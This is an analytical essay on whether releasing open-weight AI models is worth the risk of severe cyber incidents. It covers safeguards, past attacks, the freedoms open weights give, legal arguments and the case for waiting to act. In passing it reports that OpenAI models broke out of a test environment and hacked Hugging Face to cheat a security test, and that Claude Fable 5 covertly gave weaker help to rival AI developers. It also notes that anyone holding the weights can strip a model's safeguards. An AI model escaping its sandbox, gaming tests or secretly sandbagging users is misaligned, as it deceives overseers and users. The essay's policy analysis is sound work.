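# Open-weight AI models and severe cyber incidents: whether the freedom to release model weights is worth the harm

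## What releasing a model's weights changes

An open-weight AI model is one that anyone can download, run and modify, because its developer has released its weights, the numbers it learned in training. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and people can use it only through the developer's website, app or programming interface. The difference used to matter mainly to researchers and to companies choosing a supplier. It now matters for security too, because AI models have become good at breaking into computers, and by mid-2026 the best open-weight models were only a few months behind the leading closed ones in this skill.

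Even so, some writers argue that open releases should continue and that governments should act only after the first severe incidents, a position called the acceptance argument. Critics reply that nobody can recall weights once they are released, and that the people a hack would hurt never agreed to take that risk.

### What weights are

A language model converts text into numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and uses the result to determine the next piece of text. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes them as the parameters that set how a model prioritises different aspects of its input. Training adjusts the weights until the output is useful. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), and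 someone who downloads the finished weights gets the product of that spending as a set of files. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026, has 753 billion parameters, according to Z.ai's *GLM-5.3* page. At one byte each, they take up roughly 750 gigabytes, which is too much for a laptop, but a company or a criminal group can rent servers that hold them.

Most open-weight models are not open source, though people often call them that. Open-source software comes with its source code and a licence that lets anyone use, change and pass it on. The equivalent for AI would include the training data and training code, so that an outsider could rebuild the model from scratch. Most developers who publish weights do not release these. Meta's Llama models, for example, come with code for running them but not for training them, and their licence is restrictive. BLOOM, from the BigScience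 research project, comes with its data and code, but its licence limits what people may do with it.

The missing data and code make little difference to security, because the weights alone are enough for fine-tuning, which is further training that changes how a model behaves. Some closed developers sell fine-tuning too, but the altered model stays on their servers. Licences don't offer much protection either. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence expressly prohibited.

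### What the developer gives up

When somebody uses a closed model, each request goes to computers the developer controls, so the developer can intervene at several points. Filters, often smaller AI models called classifiers, can check the request before the main model processes it and the answer before the user receives it. The developer can also monitor for suspicious patterns across requests that look harmless individually, and ban accounts it finds misusing the model. If somebody finds a jailbreak, a way of getting past these safeguards, the developer can fix the safeguards for every user at once. If all of this fails, it can switch the model off.

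Closed developers rely heavily on the later steps in that chain. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, explained its reasoning in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company suspected that no developer could yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and it expected that someone would eventually find a jailbreak that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities in its Claude Fable 5. It planned to make jailbreaks narrow or difficult to develop, and to monitor closely enough to catch and shut down the ones that worked. It required 30-day retention of customer data for that purpose. This plan assumes that the developer can still respond after its safeguards first fail.

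The same statement shows how quickly a model can be withdrawn. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order barring all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and, Fortune (2026) reported, even Anthropic's own non-citizen employees, so the company disabled both models for everybody that evening. Anthropic thought the order was a mistake, arguing that the jailbreak behind it had turned up only minor flaws that other public models could also find. The government lifted its controls on 30 June, and customers got Fable 5 back the next day, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). The order cut off a product that Anthropic had deployed to hundreds of millions of people, which is one reason some users prefer a model that nobody can take away.

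*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, explains that monitoring, classifiers and bans all require control over access, which releasing the weights permanently ends. Some control remains in practice because many people use open-weight models through hosting companies, which can filter and monitor their customers' use. But anyone who wants to avoid this can run a private copy. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone switch to it. Download sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can also take a model down. Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier to many casual wrongdoers but a weak one against anyone determined, because copies survive elsewhere.

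Released weights do retain one kind of safeguard, the model's training to decline harmful requests. A downloaded copy declines them at first, but anyone who holds the weights can remove these trained refusals. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), the US counterpart of UK AISI, found that GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model, may be more robust against jailbreaks than other Chinese open-weight models. But it added that people who host such a model themselves can get around its safeguards however robust they are. Users can also weaken safeguards by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safety training while fine-tuning it for another purpose.

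Thieves could still copy the weights of a closed model, and they would then have the same freedom as someone who downloads an open one. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025, but they doubt that AI data centres could hold off the best-resourced attackers.

### Flaws, exploits and patches

The harm starts with mistakes in software. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working method of using it to break in. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not know about, so named because the maker has had zero days to fix it. A patch is a fix for a vulnerability.

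One flaw in Microsoft Windows illustrates the terms vulnerability, exploit, zero-day and patch. The vulnerability was a mistake in SMBv1, a system older Windows computers used to share files, that let an outsider run commands on a machine from across a network. The exploit was called EternalBlue. The vulnerability was a zero-day until Microsoft learned of it, and the patch was the Windows update that corrected it. A patch protects only the computers whose owners install it. In May 2017, ransomware called WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread at up to 10,000 computers an hour. Millions of machines still lacked the patch afterwards, according to Columbia SIPA (2022), the university's school of international affairs. The next attack, NotPetya, came in June. It used EternalBlue and a second tool, Mimikatz, which helped it reach machines without the flaw.

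AI models can be much better at finding vulnerabilities than at turning them into exploits, which is a separate skill. Defenders need to find vulnerabilities so they can write patches. Attackers need to find vulnerabilities and exploit them, unless they can reuse an existing exploit against a victim who has not installed the update.

### How large a severe incident is

A severe cyber incident is an attack that causes losses of about a billion dollars or more, or that stops essential services. Britain's Cyber Monitoring Centre uses a similar threshold for category 3 on its five-point scale, which covers losses of £1 billion to £5 billion, according to NFDA's *Cyber attack on JLR triggers £1.9bn economic impact* (2025). Four attacks since 2017 illustrate the range.

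WannaCry qualifies on both counts. Columbia SIPA puts its losses at about $4 billion, and it disrupted Britain's National Health Service.

NotPetya, malware that Russia's military launched against Ukraine and that then spread around the world, has the largest damage estimate. Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) reported closed ports and a $300 million loss at the shipping company Maersk alone. The usual estimate of total damages is more than $10 billion. It comes from a White House assessment that Tom Bossert, the president's senior cybersecurity official at the time of the attack, confirmed to Wired, in a passage that Xanni (2018) reproduces. That is far more than companies had declared in the first months. The Council on Foreign Relations counted $1.2 billion across all companies that had reported losses by then, but thought the real costs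 were much higher, especially for businesses near Russia's borders.

Firms that the malware never infected probably account for part of the gap. In *Pirates without Borders*, a 2020 study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva traced NotPetya's effects through supply chains. Disruption spread from the infected companies to their customers and amplified the initial drop in profits fourfold. Customers with few alternative suppliers lost the most.

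The figure for Change Healthcare, a US medical claims processor that hackers attacked in 2024, is much narrower. Becker's Hospital Review's *The financial toll of the Change Healthcare hack* gives the cost for that year as $3.09 billion: $2.2 billion to respond to the attack and $867 million in disrupted business. This covers only Change's owner, UnitedHealth Group, and leaves out the losses of the hospitals and doctors who depended on Change for payment. Emergency loans give some idea of the strain on them. UnitedHealth Group (2025) reports lending care providers $9.03 billion, of which they had repaid about half by the end of the year. Loans are not losses, so the two sums should not be added together. The $3.09 billion also excludes any costs to the people affected by the attack, who numbered about 192.7 million by the final count in Becker's Hospital Review's *Change Healthcare data breach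 toll reaches 192.7 million*.

The 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover halted factories for over a month. The Cyber Monitoring Centre estimated that it cost the British economy £1.9 billion, which *Jaguar cyberattack the UK's most expensive to date* (Hallam, 2025) converts to about $2.5 billion. *Jaguar Land Rover hack cost £1.9bn* (Reeves, 2025) gives the upper end of the estimate as £2.1 billion. Infosecurity Magazine's *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss* explains that the estimate includes business interruption at suppliers and the cost of responding to the attack and rebuilding computer systems. The estimate excludes losses outside Britain. The attack affected more than 5,000 British organisations.

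These figures can't be used to rank the four attacks, because the Change Healthcare figure is one company's bill, the Jaguar Land Rover figure is one country's loss, and the WannaCry and NotPetya figures are worldwide totals. They do show that a single attack can cost billions. Attackers could do this much damage without AI, since WannaCry and NotPetya both happened in 2017, years before any language model could write a working exploit.

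Uplift is how much more an attacker can achieve with a model than without it. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond that from models and tools already available, so a model that only matches an available one may add very little. Bengio and colleagues warn that judging releases one at a time can mislead, because many small additions can sum to a large one. Expected harm is the sum of possible losses, each multiplied by its probability. To use invented numbers, a release that raised the yearly chance of a $10 billion attack by one percentage point would add $100 million a year in expected harm.

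### The releases of 2026

These questions became urgent in the spring of 2026. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. In the model's system card, a document of test results, Anthropic said this was because of the large increase in the model's capabilities. It offered selected organisations access for defensive security work through Project Glasswing. The programmer Simon Willison, who was not among these trusted partners, found the risks credible and called the extra time for defenders "a reasonable trade-off". UK AISI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, a closed model from OpenAI, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing in 2023.

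The capability lag is the number of months between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. During that time, defenders can use the strongest closed models to find and patch flaws before attackers can run an equally capable model without safeguards.

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights on 16 June, four days after Anthropic had to switch off Fable 5. CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at that date, with hacking skills like those of a closed Claude model from February. Another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and scheduled its weights for release by 27 July. CAISI and its British government counterpart, UK AISI, tested K3 together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it above GLM-5.2 and well below the best closed models.

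Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Z.ai wrote that the model's hacking ability had "developed faster than we expected" and held the weights back for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated them. On 17 August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded with a public warning about open-weight models with hacking skills at or near the state of the art. Z.ai published the weights anyway. By 6 September, its page showed 410,074 downloads over the previous month, three fine-tuned versions and 37 quantizations, which are compressed copies that need less memory to run.

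## The freedoms that open weights give

People who defend open weights usually appeal to liberty, which here covers five separate goods: access that no company or government can withdraw, privacy, freedom from a provider's rules, freedom to study and change the model, and protection against a few firms gaining too much power. These goods benefit different people, and some do not depend on releasing the most capable models.

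### Access that nobody can withdraw

Permanent access matters most to businesses that build on a model. In *The Case For Open-Weight Models And Why We Can't Trust Frontier Labs*, the security engineer Niels Provos (2026) points out that a company can keep a tested version of a database or code library for as long as it likes. But the provider of a closed model may raise the price, change how the model behaves or retire it, and the customer has no older copy to fall back on. Provos regards the high bills of early 2026 as a symptom of this dependence. Uber, for example, used up its yearly budget for Anthropic's tools within months and then limited each employee to $1,500 per tool per month.

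The essay appeared two days after the US order that led Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. Anthropic complained that the order gave no specific details of the security concern. Provos cites reports in Axios and the Wall Street Journal that the case against Fable 5 came from Amazon, Anthropic's largest investor. Amazon's researchers had got past the model's safeguards, and its chief executive took the results to senior officials. Customers had no say in the shutdown. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, treated the episode as a warning against relying on a handful of American providers.

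The order lasted 18 days. The Commerce Department lifted it after a review, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). Anthropic's other models and rivals such as GPT-5.5 stayed available throughout, so customers who could easily switch probably lost little. The episode shows that a government can cut off a closed model overnight, but it is weaker evidence that losing access does lasting damage. Foreign users have more reason to worry than Americans, because the order targeted them and they cannot vote out the government that issued it.

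Downloading a model reduces this dependence but doesn't end it. Armilla's *The AI Market Will Not Belong to Five Models* lists what a user may still need from others, including cloud servers, restricted chips and security updates. New versions may also stop coming. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) mentions reports that Beijing was considering export controls on new open-weight models. Existing copies would keep working but become increasingly outdated.

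### Privacy

Privacy matters most to people whose government is watching them. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Gladstein, 2026) describes a dissident who needs AI to plan a protest overnight. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, the provider can read her questions, her government can ask the provider for them, and a spy or a rogue employee can steal them. Alex Gladstein, who trains activists for the Human Rights Foundation, adds that closed models generally require a credit card from a trusted bank, which excludes billions of people. The free versions of ChatGPT and Claude weaken his point about payment, but they carry the same privacy risks.

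Privacy also conflicts with the safeguards on closed models, because a provider that kept no records would find it much harder to detect misuse. Anthropic acknowledged that keeping Fable 5 customers' data to investigate jailbreaks hurt its relationship with them.

However, the strongest open-weight models do not give a lone activist full privacy. Gladstein concedes that models small enough for a phone are too weak to run the AI assistants activists need. Many open models run on a laptop, but Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters according to Krikorian (2026) in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, is far too large for one. Someone who rents servers for such a model has to trust the company that owns them. So it is mostly organisations that can afford their own machines that can use the strongest models privately.

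### Freedom from a provider's rules

Closed providers set rules for everyone and enforce them with imperfect filters. Provos received a warning for reading Old Germanic runes, and a routine seven-step search for vulnerabilities stalled after two steps because the model refused to continue. The newsletter Resilient Cyber reports similar frustration among security researchers in private chat groups.

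The download site Hugging Face ran into the same problem in July 2026, after OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked the company to cheat on a security test. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the work because the evidence contained real attack commands. Uren recounts that Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware instead. The company worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days, and none of the sensitive data left its machines.

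Rules can also protect the provider's own business. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it disclosed in the system card that the model would deliberately give weaker help to people developing frontier language models, and that users would not see this. Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Within days, after protests, the company began openly passing such requests to another of its models instead. Provos compares the original design to a compiler, the program that turns source code into working software, that silently produces faulty results when the code is for a rival compiler. Users who know this can happen can't be sure whether a bad answer is an ordinary mistake. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the entrepreneur Andy Konwinski (2026) objects less to any particular decision by Anthropic than to its assumption that the decision was "theirs to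 make".

Of the five freedoms, this one is the most closely tied to the harm. The filter that blocked Hugging Face's investigators is meant to stop attackers, and a model without it will help investigators and attackers alike.

### Freedom to study and change the model

Researchers and small developers gain most from being able to inspect and alter a model. In the Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026), Katie Steen-James argues that weights alone give users only part of the freedom to study and modify a model. Finding out why a model gives a certain answer, for instance, may require the training data and code. The institute Ai2 releases both with its model Olmo. This let researchers add new facts to the training data and watch Olmo memorise or forget them, which they could not have done with weights alone.

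Fine-tuning can still undo behaviour the developer wanted. In *Open vs. Closed*, Jay Stanley (2025), a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, gives the example of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that avoided subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre. The search company Perplexity published a fine-tuned version intended to remove the censorship. Stanley is unsure how thoroughly this works, especially if a developer has removed the disfavoured material from the training data, but outsiders cannot attempt it at all with a closed model.

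### Protection against concentrated power

Even people who never use AI would benefit if no small group of companies controlled it. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute considers this the clearest argument for open models, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. She would treat the technology as a public good. Stanley adds that open research spreads expertise, which leads to more models, each with less influence.

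How much released weights achieve here is debatable. They let other companies compete to host and adapt a model, but they don't give anyone the money, chips or data to train the next one. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, therefore doubt that open weights can democratise AI as much as their advocates hope. An earlier study by Seger, listed on her GovAI profile page (*Elizabeth Seger*), examines open-sourcing highly capable models and also evaluates other ways of pursuing the same objectives.

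### The open letter of July 2026

Most of these arguments appear in *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter dated 24 July 2026. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, says Microsoft coordinated the letter and reads it as an attempt to prevent US restrictions on open-weight models. The signatories argue that open weights let startups, universities and public bodies use advanced AI without training it themselves or paying top prices for every task. They expect competition among developers, cloud companies and chipmakers to lower costs, and want customers to control their own data and avoid being tied to one supplier. They also call closed models potential single points of failure that could be breached or fail in ways outsiders cannot detect.

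The signatories acknowledge that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", that a developer loses control of released weights, and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. They still oppose a ban, partly because they think defenders need models comparable to those of attackers. They want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", but the letter does not estimate how likely or how large those harms might be. Their requests to government include computing power for startups and researchers, and caution about restricting distillation (training one model on another's outputs).

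The list of signatories to *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* grew quickly. NVIDIA's copy (2026), the version first published on 24 July, has 25 names. Willison counted 235 companies on 2 August, and Microsoft's copy (2026) had about 270 later that month.

Many of the signatories would make money from wider use of open weights. NVIDIA and AMD sell the chips that run the models, Amazon and CoreWeave rent out servers, and Together AI and Fireworks AI host open models for customers. Meta and Mistral have released open weights. Companies that buy AI, such as Uber, would benefit from lower prices. The support of OpenAI and Google is harder to explain this way, because their leading models are closed, although both have also released open ones. Some signatories, such as Comcast and Siemens, are also plausible targets of hackers, so they would bear part of the risk they are asking governments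 to tolerate.

Anthropic did not sign, and published its own position three days later. It has the opposite commercial interest, since open-weight models compete with the closed ones it sells. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, the computer scientist Yoav Artzi (2026) complains that self-interest on all sides has kept the debate shallow. The number of signatures is therefore weak evidence of whether the arguments are right.

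### Harm to others and Mill's principle

John Stuart Mill's harm principle, set out in *On Liberty* (1859), is that society may coerce people only to prevent harm to others, and never merely for their own good. It protects most private use of an open-weight model, such as translating letters or analysing data at home, because this puts nobody else in danger. Publishing the weights is different, because it gives a tool to strangers, some of whom may use it against people who never agreed to the risk. Mill thought a "definite risk of damage" to others was enough for an act to lose the principle's protection, even if no damage had yet occurred.

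A defender of release can reply that the hacker does the harm, not the publisher. Mill considered a similar case, the sale of poisons, which people buy for innocent purposes as well as for murder. He opposed a ban because it would deprive honest buyers. But he was willing to require sellers to label the poison and record who bought it, how much and for what purpose. He also warned that one can describe almost any legitimate freedom as making some crime easier.

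Mill's reasoning counts against banning open weights simply because criminals might use them. But his compromise, a register of buyers, does not work well for open weights, because anyone can copy a downloaded model and pass it on without leaving a record. A closed provider's accounts and records resemble such a register more closely. The harm principle therefore does not settle whether a particular release is acceptable. That depends on how much danger the release adds for other people, and on whether anything short of withholding the weights would reduce that danger.

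### Whether code is speech

In the United States, defenders of publication also have a legal argument, often called "code is speech". It goes back to Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics who wrote an encryption program called Snuffle in the 1990s. Export rules required a licence to publish it, and the State Department refused him one. Bernstein sued, and in 1999 a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, rejected the government's appeal by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*. Judge Betty Fletcher reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas much as mathematicians use equations, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Federal appeals court strikes down encryption policy*.

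The decision has no legal force, because Hug (1999), in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, withdrew it that September so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, and the government settled before they ruled. It was also narrower than the slogan, since the majority relied on the fact that people write source code for other people to read, and gave no opinion on object code, which is meant for machines. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights are more like object code, because even an expert cannot read billions of numbers and see what they mean, and their main use is to make a computer do something. Lawfare, which published Rozenshtein's article, has also published the opposite view, that language models have a clear claim to be pure speech.

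Later rulings are less favorable to publishers than *Bernstein* was. In 2001 another appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld a ban on distributing it because the law targeted what the program did. Judge Krause (2026) went further in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, a case about files for 3D-printing guns. Her court held that the First Amendment's protection of free speech does not cover purely functional code with no expressive purpose or use, and that judges must consider who is communicating with whom and what the code is for. She added that laws against distributing destructive viruses or ransomware are not automatically unconstitutional. The court did not decide whether the gun files were speech, because the company had supplied too few facts. The company has since asked the Supreme Court to take the case.

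None of these cases concerned model weights, so the question remains open. If publishers won, the US government would have to justify its restrictions, but publishers would not gain a right to release every model. Rozenshtein expects that where releasing weights does express a message, courts would apply a test that the government can pass if its interest is important and unrelated to suppressing speech, and if it restricts no more speech than necessary. Preventing serious hacks could plausibly count as such an interest. In *The Once And Future Fable #5*, Zvi quotes the policy writer Dean Ball, who wants courts to protect frontier AI as expression but thinks his allies must move beyond "code is speech" to win that protection.

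### Which freedoms need the strongest weights

If developers held back only their most capable weights, users would keep much of the freedom that open weights give. Users could instead have an open model some months behind the best, or hosted access to a closed model with a legal guarantee against sudden withdrawal. The table gives a rough judgement of how well each would substitute for the withheld weights.

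| Freedom | A weaker open model | Guaranteed hosted access |
|---|---|---|
| Access nobody can withdraw | Good fallback for most work | Partial, since governments can change the law |
| Privacy | Good for simpler tasks | Poor if the provider monitors use |
| Freedom from a provider's rules | Good where the model is capable enough | Partial, through exemptions for vetted users |
| Freedom to study and change | Good for most research | Partial, through paid fine-tuning |
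| Protection against concentrated power | Good only if the gap stays small | Poor, since the provider keeps control |

Provos's advice fits the middle column. He recommends ordinary software wherever it is sufficient, open-weight models for running products, and leading closed models for offline work such as testing. None of this requires the newest weights to be open. He also reports finding new vulnerabilities with GLM-5.1, an older open model, and attributes this mainly to the software that guides the model through each step. If he is right, many defenders could manage with weaker models, but so could many attackers, so holding back the newest weights would also prevent less harm.

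Hosted access would satisfy many people who just want to use a good model. Rozenshtein observes that most users already reach AI through closed models or the cloud and don't need the weights. But any guarantee of access would have to be stronger than what customers had in June 2026. Anthropic has called for a transparent and fair legal process for blocking unsafe models, which might prevent another abrupt shutdown. Even so, a company in Canada or India would still depend on American law, and a dissident would still have to send her plans to a computer that someone else controls.

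Concentrated power is the hardest problem to solve with either substitute. An open model a few months behind the best ones still gives most customers a credible alternative, as the spread of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 suggests, but one years behind puts little pressure on the companies selling the best models. A short delay before release would therefore only slightly weaken the protection that open models give against concentrated power, while a permanent ban on strong open models would remove most of it.

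## Should society accept the first severe incidents and act afterwards?

Holding back only the strongest weights would preserve most of these freedoms, but somebody would have to persuade developers or governments to do it. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander advises AI safety advocates not to try yet. He worries most that an AI far cleverer than people could one day seize control. He is neutral on open weights. He doubts they can last, and he would be shocked if their defenders avoided even a small disaster. But he would rather let the danger become obvious than spend effort on an immediate ban.

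### Alexander's five premises

Alexander doesn't number the steps of his argument, but it relies on five premises.

1. Advocates should press for action before a disaster only where waiting for the first one would be too late. People resent even small precautions beforehand and demand drastic ones afterwards.
2. The harm from hacking grows gradually and has a limit. Criminals will use open models to cause billions of dollars in damage, but governments will act long before the internet collapses.
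3. Governments react strongly, perhaps too strongly, once something bad has happened. Alexander cites the 11 September attacks, COVID-19 and the July 2026 hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models.
4. An early campaign against open weights would fail. Their supporters are powerful and sure they are right, so fighting them would use up influence that advocates need for dangers that give no warning.
5. The freedoms deserve a trial. If AI becomes central to life, open weights could decide whether people own their tools or depend on a few companies. Other ways of avoiding that dependence exist, but they are fewer and harder.

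Takeover by a superintelligent AI meets Alexander's test for early action, because such an AI would hide its intentions until it could win. Criminals don't wait like this, so the harm to their first victims warns everyone else. Alexander extends this reasoning to biological attacks, where he expects AI to double the number of deaths before it multiplies them a thousandfold. He admits that such attacks are so rare, and AI improves so quickly, that nobody might attempt one between those two stages.

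For hacking, the plan works only if he is right about both the harm and the political response. If the first attack is enormous, a strong reaction comes too late to prevent it. If attacks grow slowly but governments don't respond, the damage continues.

### Tactics, law and morality

Alexander's main claim is that people who worry about AI should not campaign for a ban. This is narrower than the claim that severe hacks are acceptable, which readers could easily take from the essay. It is advice about where to use limited influence, and somebody could follow it while believing that every release of a strong model is wrong.

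Whether the law should permit release is a separate question. The companies behind the July open letter think it should, and Alexander comes close to agreeing when he says critics owe open weights a chance. But a legislator could permit release for reasons unrelated to its merits. For example, a national ban would not stop foreign developers from publishing, and it might be impossible to enforce against people who download their models.

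The moral claim, that the benefits justify the harm, is the hardest to defend, and Alexander barely argues for it. He admits that accepting billion-dollar hacks sounds callous. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made a fuller case for accepting harm in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025). He advised people focused on AI takeover not to oppose releasing models that could significantly help amateurs make weapons of mass destruction, even though he estimated that such releases would cause about 100,000 deaths a year in expectation. He thought open models might reduce the larger danger of takeover by speeding up safety research and making society more aware of AI. He expected releasing more capable models to do more harm than good.

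Many critics of open release also stop short of a ban. Alexander says most AI safety organisations have stayed quietly neutral, which is roughly right, though some attach conditions. Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), told Canadian parliamentarians that developers should open every model they safely can. He also warned, according to openparliament.ca, that releasing ever more capable models indefinitely could make the world unstable. Anthropic wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Alexander's advice would allow such a rule, since he doesn't object to good policies that happen to hurt open weights, as long as their supporters admit that they do.

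### Copies that nobody can recall

A ban passed after the first severe incident would come too late to contain the model that caused it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2025) lists irreversible spread among the reasons open models are hard to manage. For example, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI delayed its open model gpt-oss in 2025 for extra safety testing, and that after the release people published hundreds of versions with the safeguards stripped out.

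A ban imposed after the first severe incidents would take a great deal of freedom from lawful users, because universities, employers and hosting companies would mostly obey it. Attackers would keep their copies of the weights and whatever ability they already had.

EternalBlue, the exploit behind WannaCry, shows how badly this can go. The US National Security Agency (NSA) developed it and kept it secret for its own operations until a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained it. Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it used on 14 March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published the exploit on 14 April, and WannaCry struck on 12 May, 59 days after the patch. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, slowed the outbreak that day by registering a web address that the malware checked before spreading.

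WannaCry was a very clear warning, and a free patch was available for the flaw it exploited. Yet NotPetya used the same exploit, EternalBlue, on 27 June, only 46 days later, and did more damage. By then no law could have withdrawn EternalBlue from circulation. The only useful response was to patch computers, and too many owners had not done so.

A released model is worse than EternalBlue in that it can search for new flaws, whereas EternalBlue attacked one flaw and became less useful with every installed patch. But defenders can also use the largest open models, while EternalBlue had almost no legitimate use. Those models also need expensive servers, while anyone could run EternalBlue.

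Alexander could reply that a later ban only has to stop the next, stronger model. Old copies become less dangerous as defenders fix the flaws those copies can find. Governments also keep some control after release. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work if they target the right chokepoints. A government could also punish companies that use a banned foreign model, although that would do little to stop a criminal gang from using it.

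The programmer antirez adds that withholding weights doesn't guarantee safety either, because a closed model is a few terabytes of data that one employee with access and bad intentions could leak. He thinks such leaks are a bigger danger than planned releases, which usually come after testing and after similar models have been available online for a while. EternalBlue supports his point, since the NSA never meant to publish it. Still, a closed model may never leak, so releasing the weights gives strangers access they might not otherwise get.

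Because the release of model weights can't be reversed, the model behind a first severe incident would remain available even after a ban. Society would therefore be accepting that incident and every later attack the model makes possible until defenders catch up. Alexander writes as if it would be accepting only the first incident, followed by a ban.

### A jump with no small incident first

Alexander expects hacking to get worse gradually enough for governments to notice. But damage need not grow steadily just because a model's skills do. An attack is a series of tasks, from finding a flaw to exploiting it and spreading through a network. A model that fails at one task may achieve nothing until it can do that task too, and then the whole attack works.

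The damage also depends on how many computers share a flaw. The people who released WannaCry made mistakes, including the web address that let Hutchins slow it, but the malware still caused a severe incident. Most of its victims had had no smaller incident to learn from.

Some attackers will deliberately hold back. Alexander argues that a superintelligent AI would give no warning, just as Japan hid its plans before Pearl Harbor so it could strike suddenly. Governments that hack have the same motive to hide their plans. A state preparing for war would gain little from a small attack that led its enemy to patch the flaws it planned to use. By Alexander's test, the threat from states may call for early action even if the threat from ordinary criminals doesn't.

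The best answer relies on the capability lag of open models, which Alexander puts at about six months. Governments and software makers can use that time to prepare. *Some thoughts on open-source AI* takes a similar view but prefers a gap of a year or two. It proposes that if open models catch up, developers should have to let defenders use a new model before releasing its weights.

Open release may also reveal dangers sooner. Thousands of people with bad motives will try a released model, so its worst uses should appear early, while those of a closed model may stay hidden until someone gets past its safeguards.

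The lag between closed and open models gives defenders time to patch. It doesn't help much in winning political support for acting before an incident, because tests on a closed model show only what open models will probably do later. Alexander, in arguing for waiting, assumes that people ignore this kind of forecast.

### An incident that changes nothing

An attack will lead to a ban on open weights only if people notice it, blame AI for it and conclude that AI needs restraint. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* examines each of these steps in a framework meant for the danger of superintelligence. It argues that a cyberattack on essential services would not necessarily lead people to take all three.

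The public notices a cyberattack mainly when it disrupts everyday life. In 2015, hackers cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours. The attack was technically impressive but little noticed outside the security community. In 2021, hackers used ransomware to lock the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the southeastern United States. They never reached the pipeline's control systems, but the company stopped the flow itself, and Americans remember the queues for petrol.

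Gradual growth, which Alexander finds reassuring, can also make attacks easier to ignore. He points out that hundreds of people get hacked every day. If the public already treats hacking as normal, a slow rise may never cause the alarm he is waiting for. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* gives the example of a July 2026 attack on Minnesota water utilities, in which AI's role remained unconfirmed.

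Proving that an open model was involved is harder still, because someone who runs a model privately leaves no records with its developer. The Hugging Face incident shows the value of such records. Hugging Face's own analysis did not identify the culprit, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*. OpenAI discovered that its own models were responsible and admitted it. After an attack with a downloaded model, no company would be in a position to make that discovery.

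Investigators do have other clues. In a breach of nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026, they could tell that AI was used from the speed of the code changes. Politicians may also impose a ban on suspicion alone, but they then risk restricting the wrong thing, such as a closed model that had nothing to do with the attack.

Alexander wants advocates to state honestly what they expect and then wait. That works better if everyone agrees in advance on what would count as the warning, and specific predictions would help them do so. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, makes nine falsifiable predictions about how a first major attack might happen.

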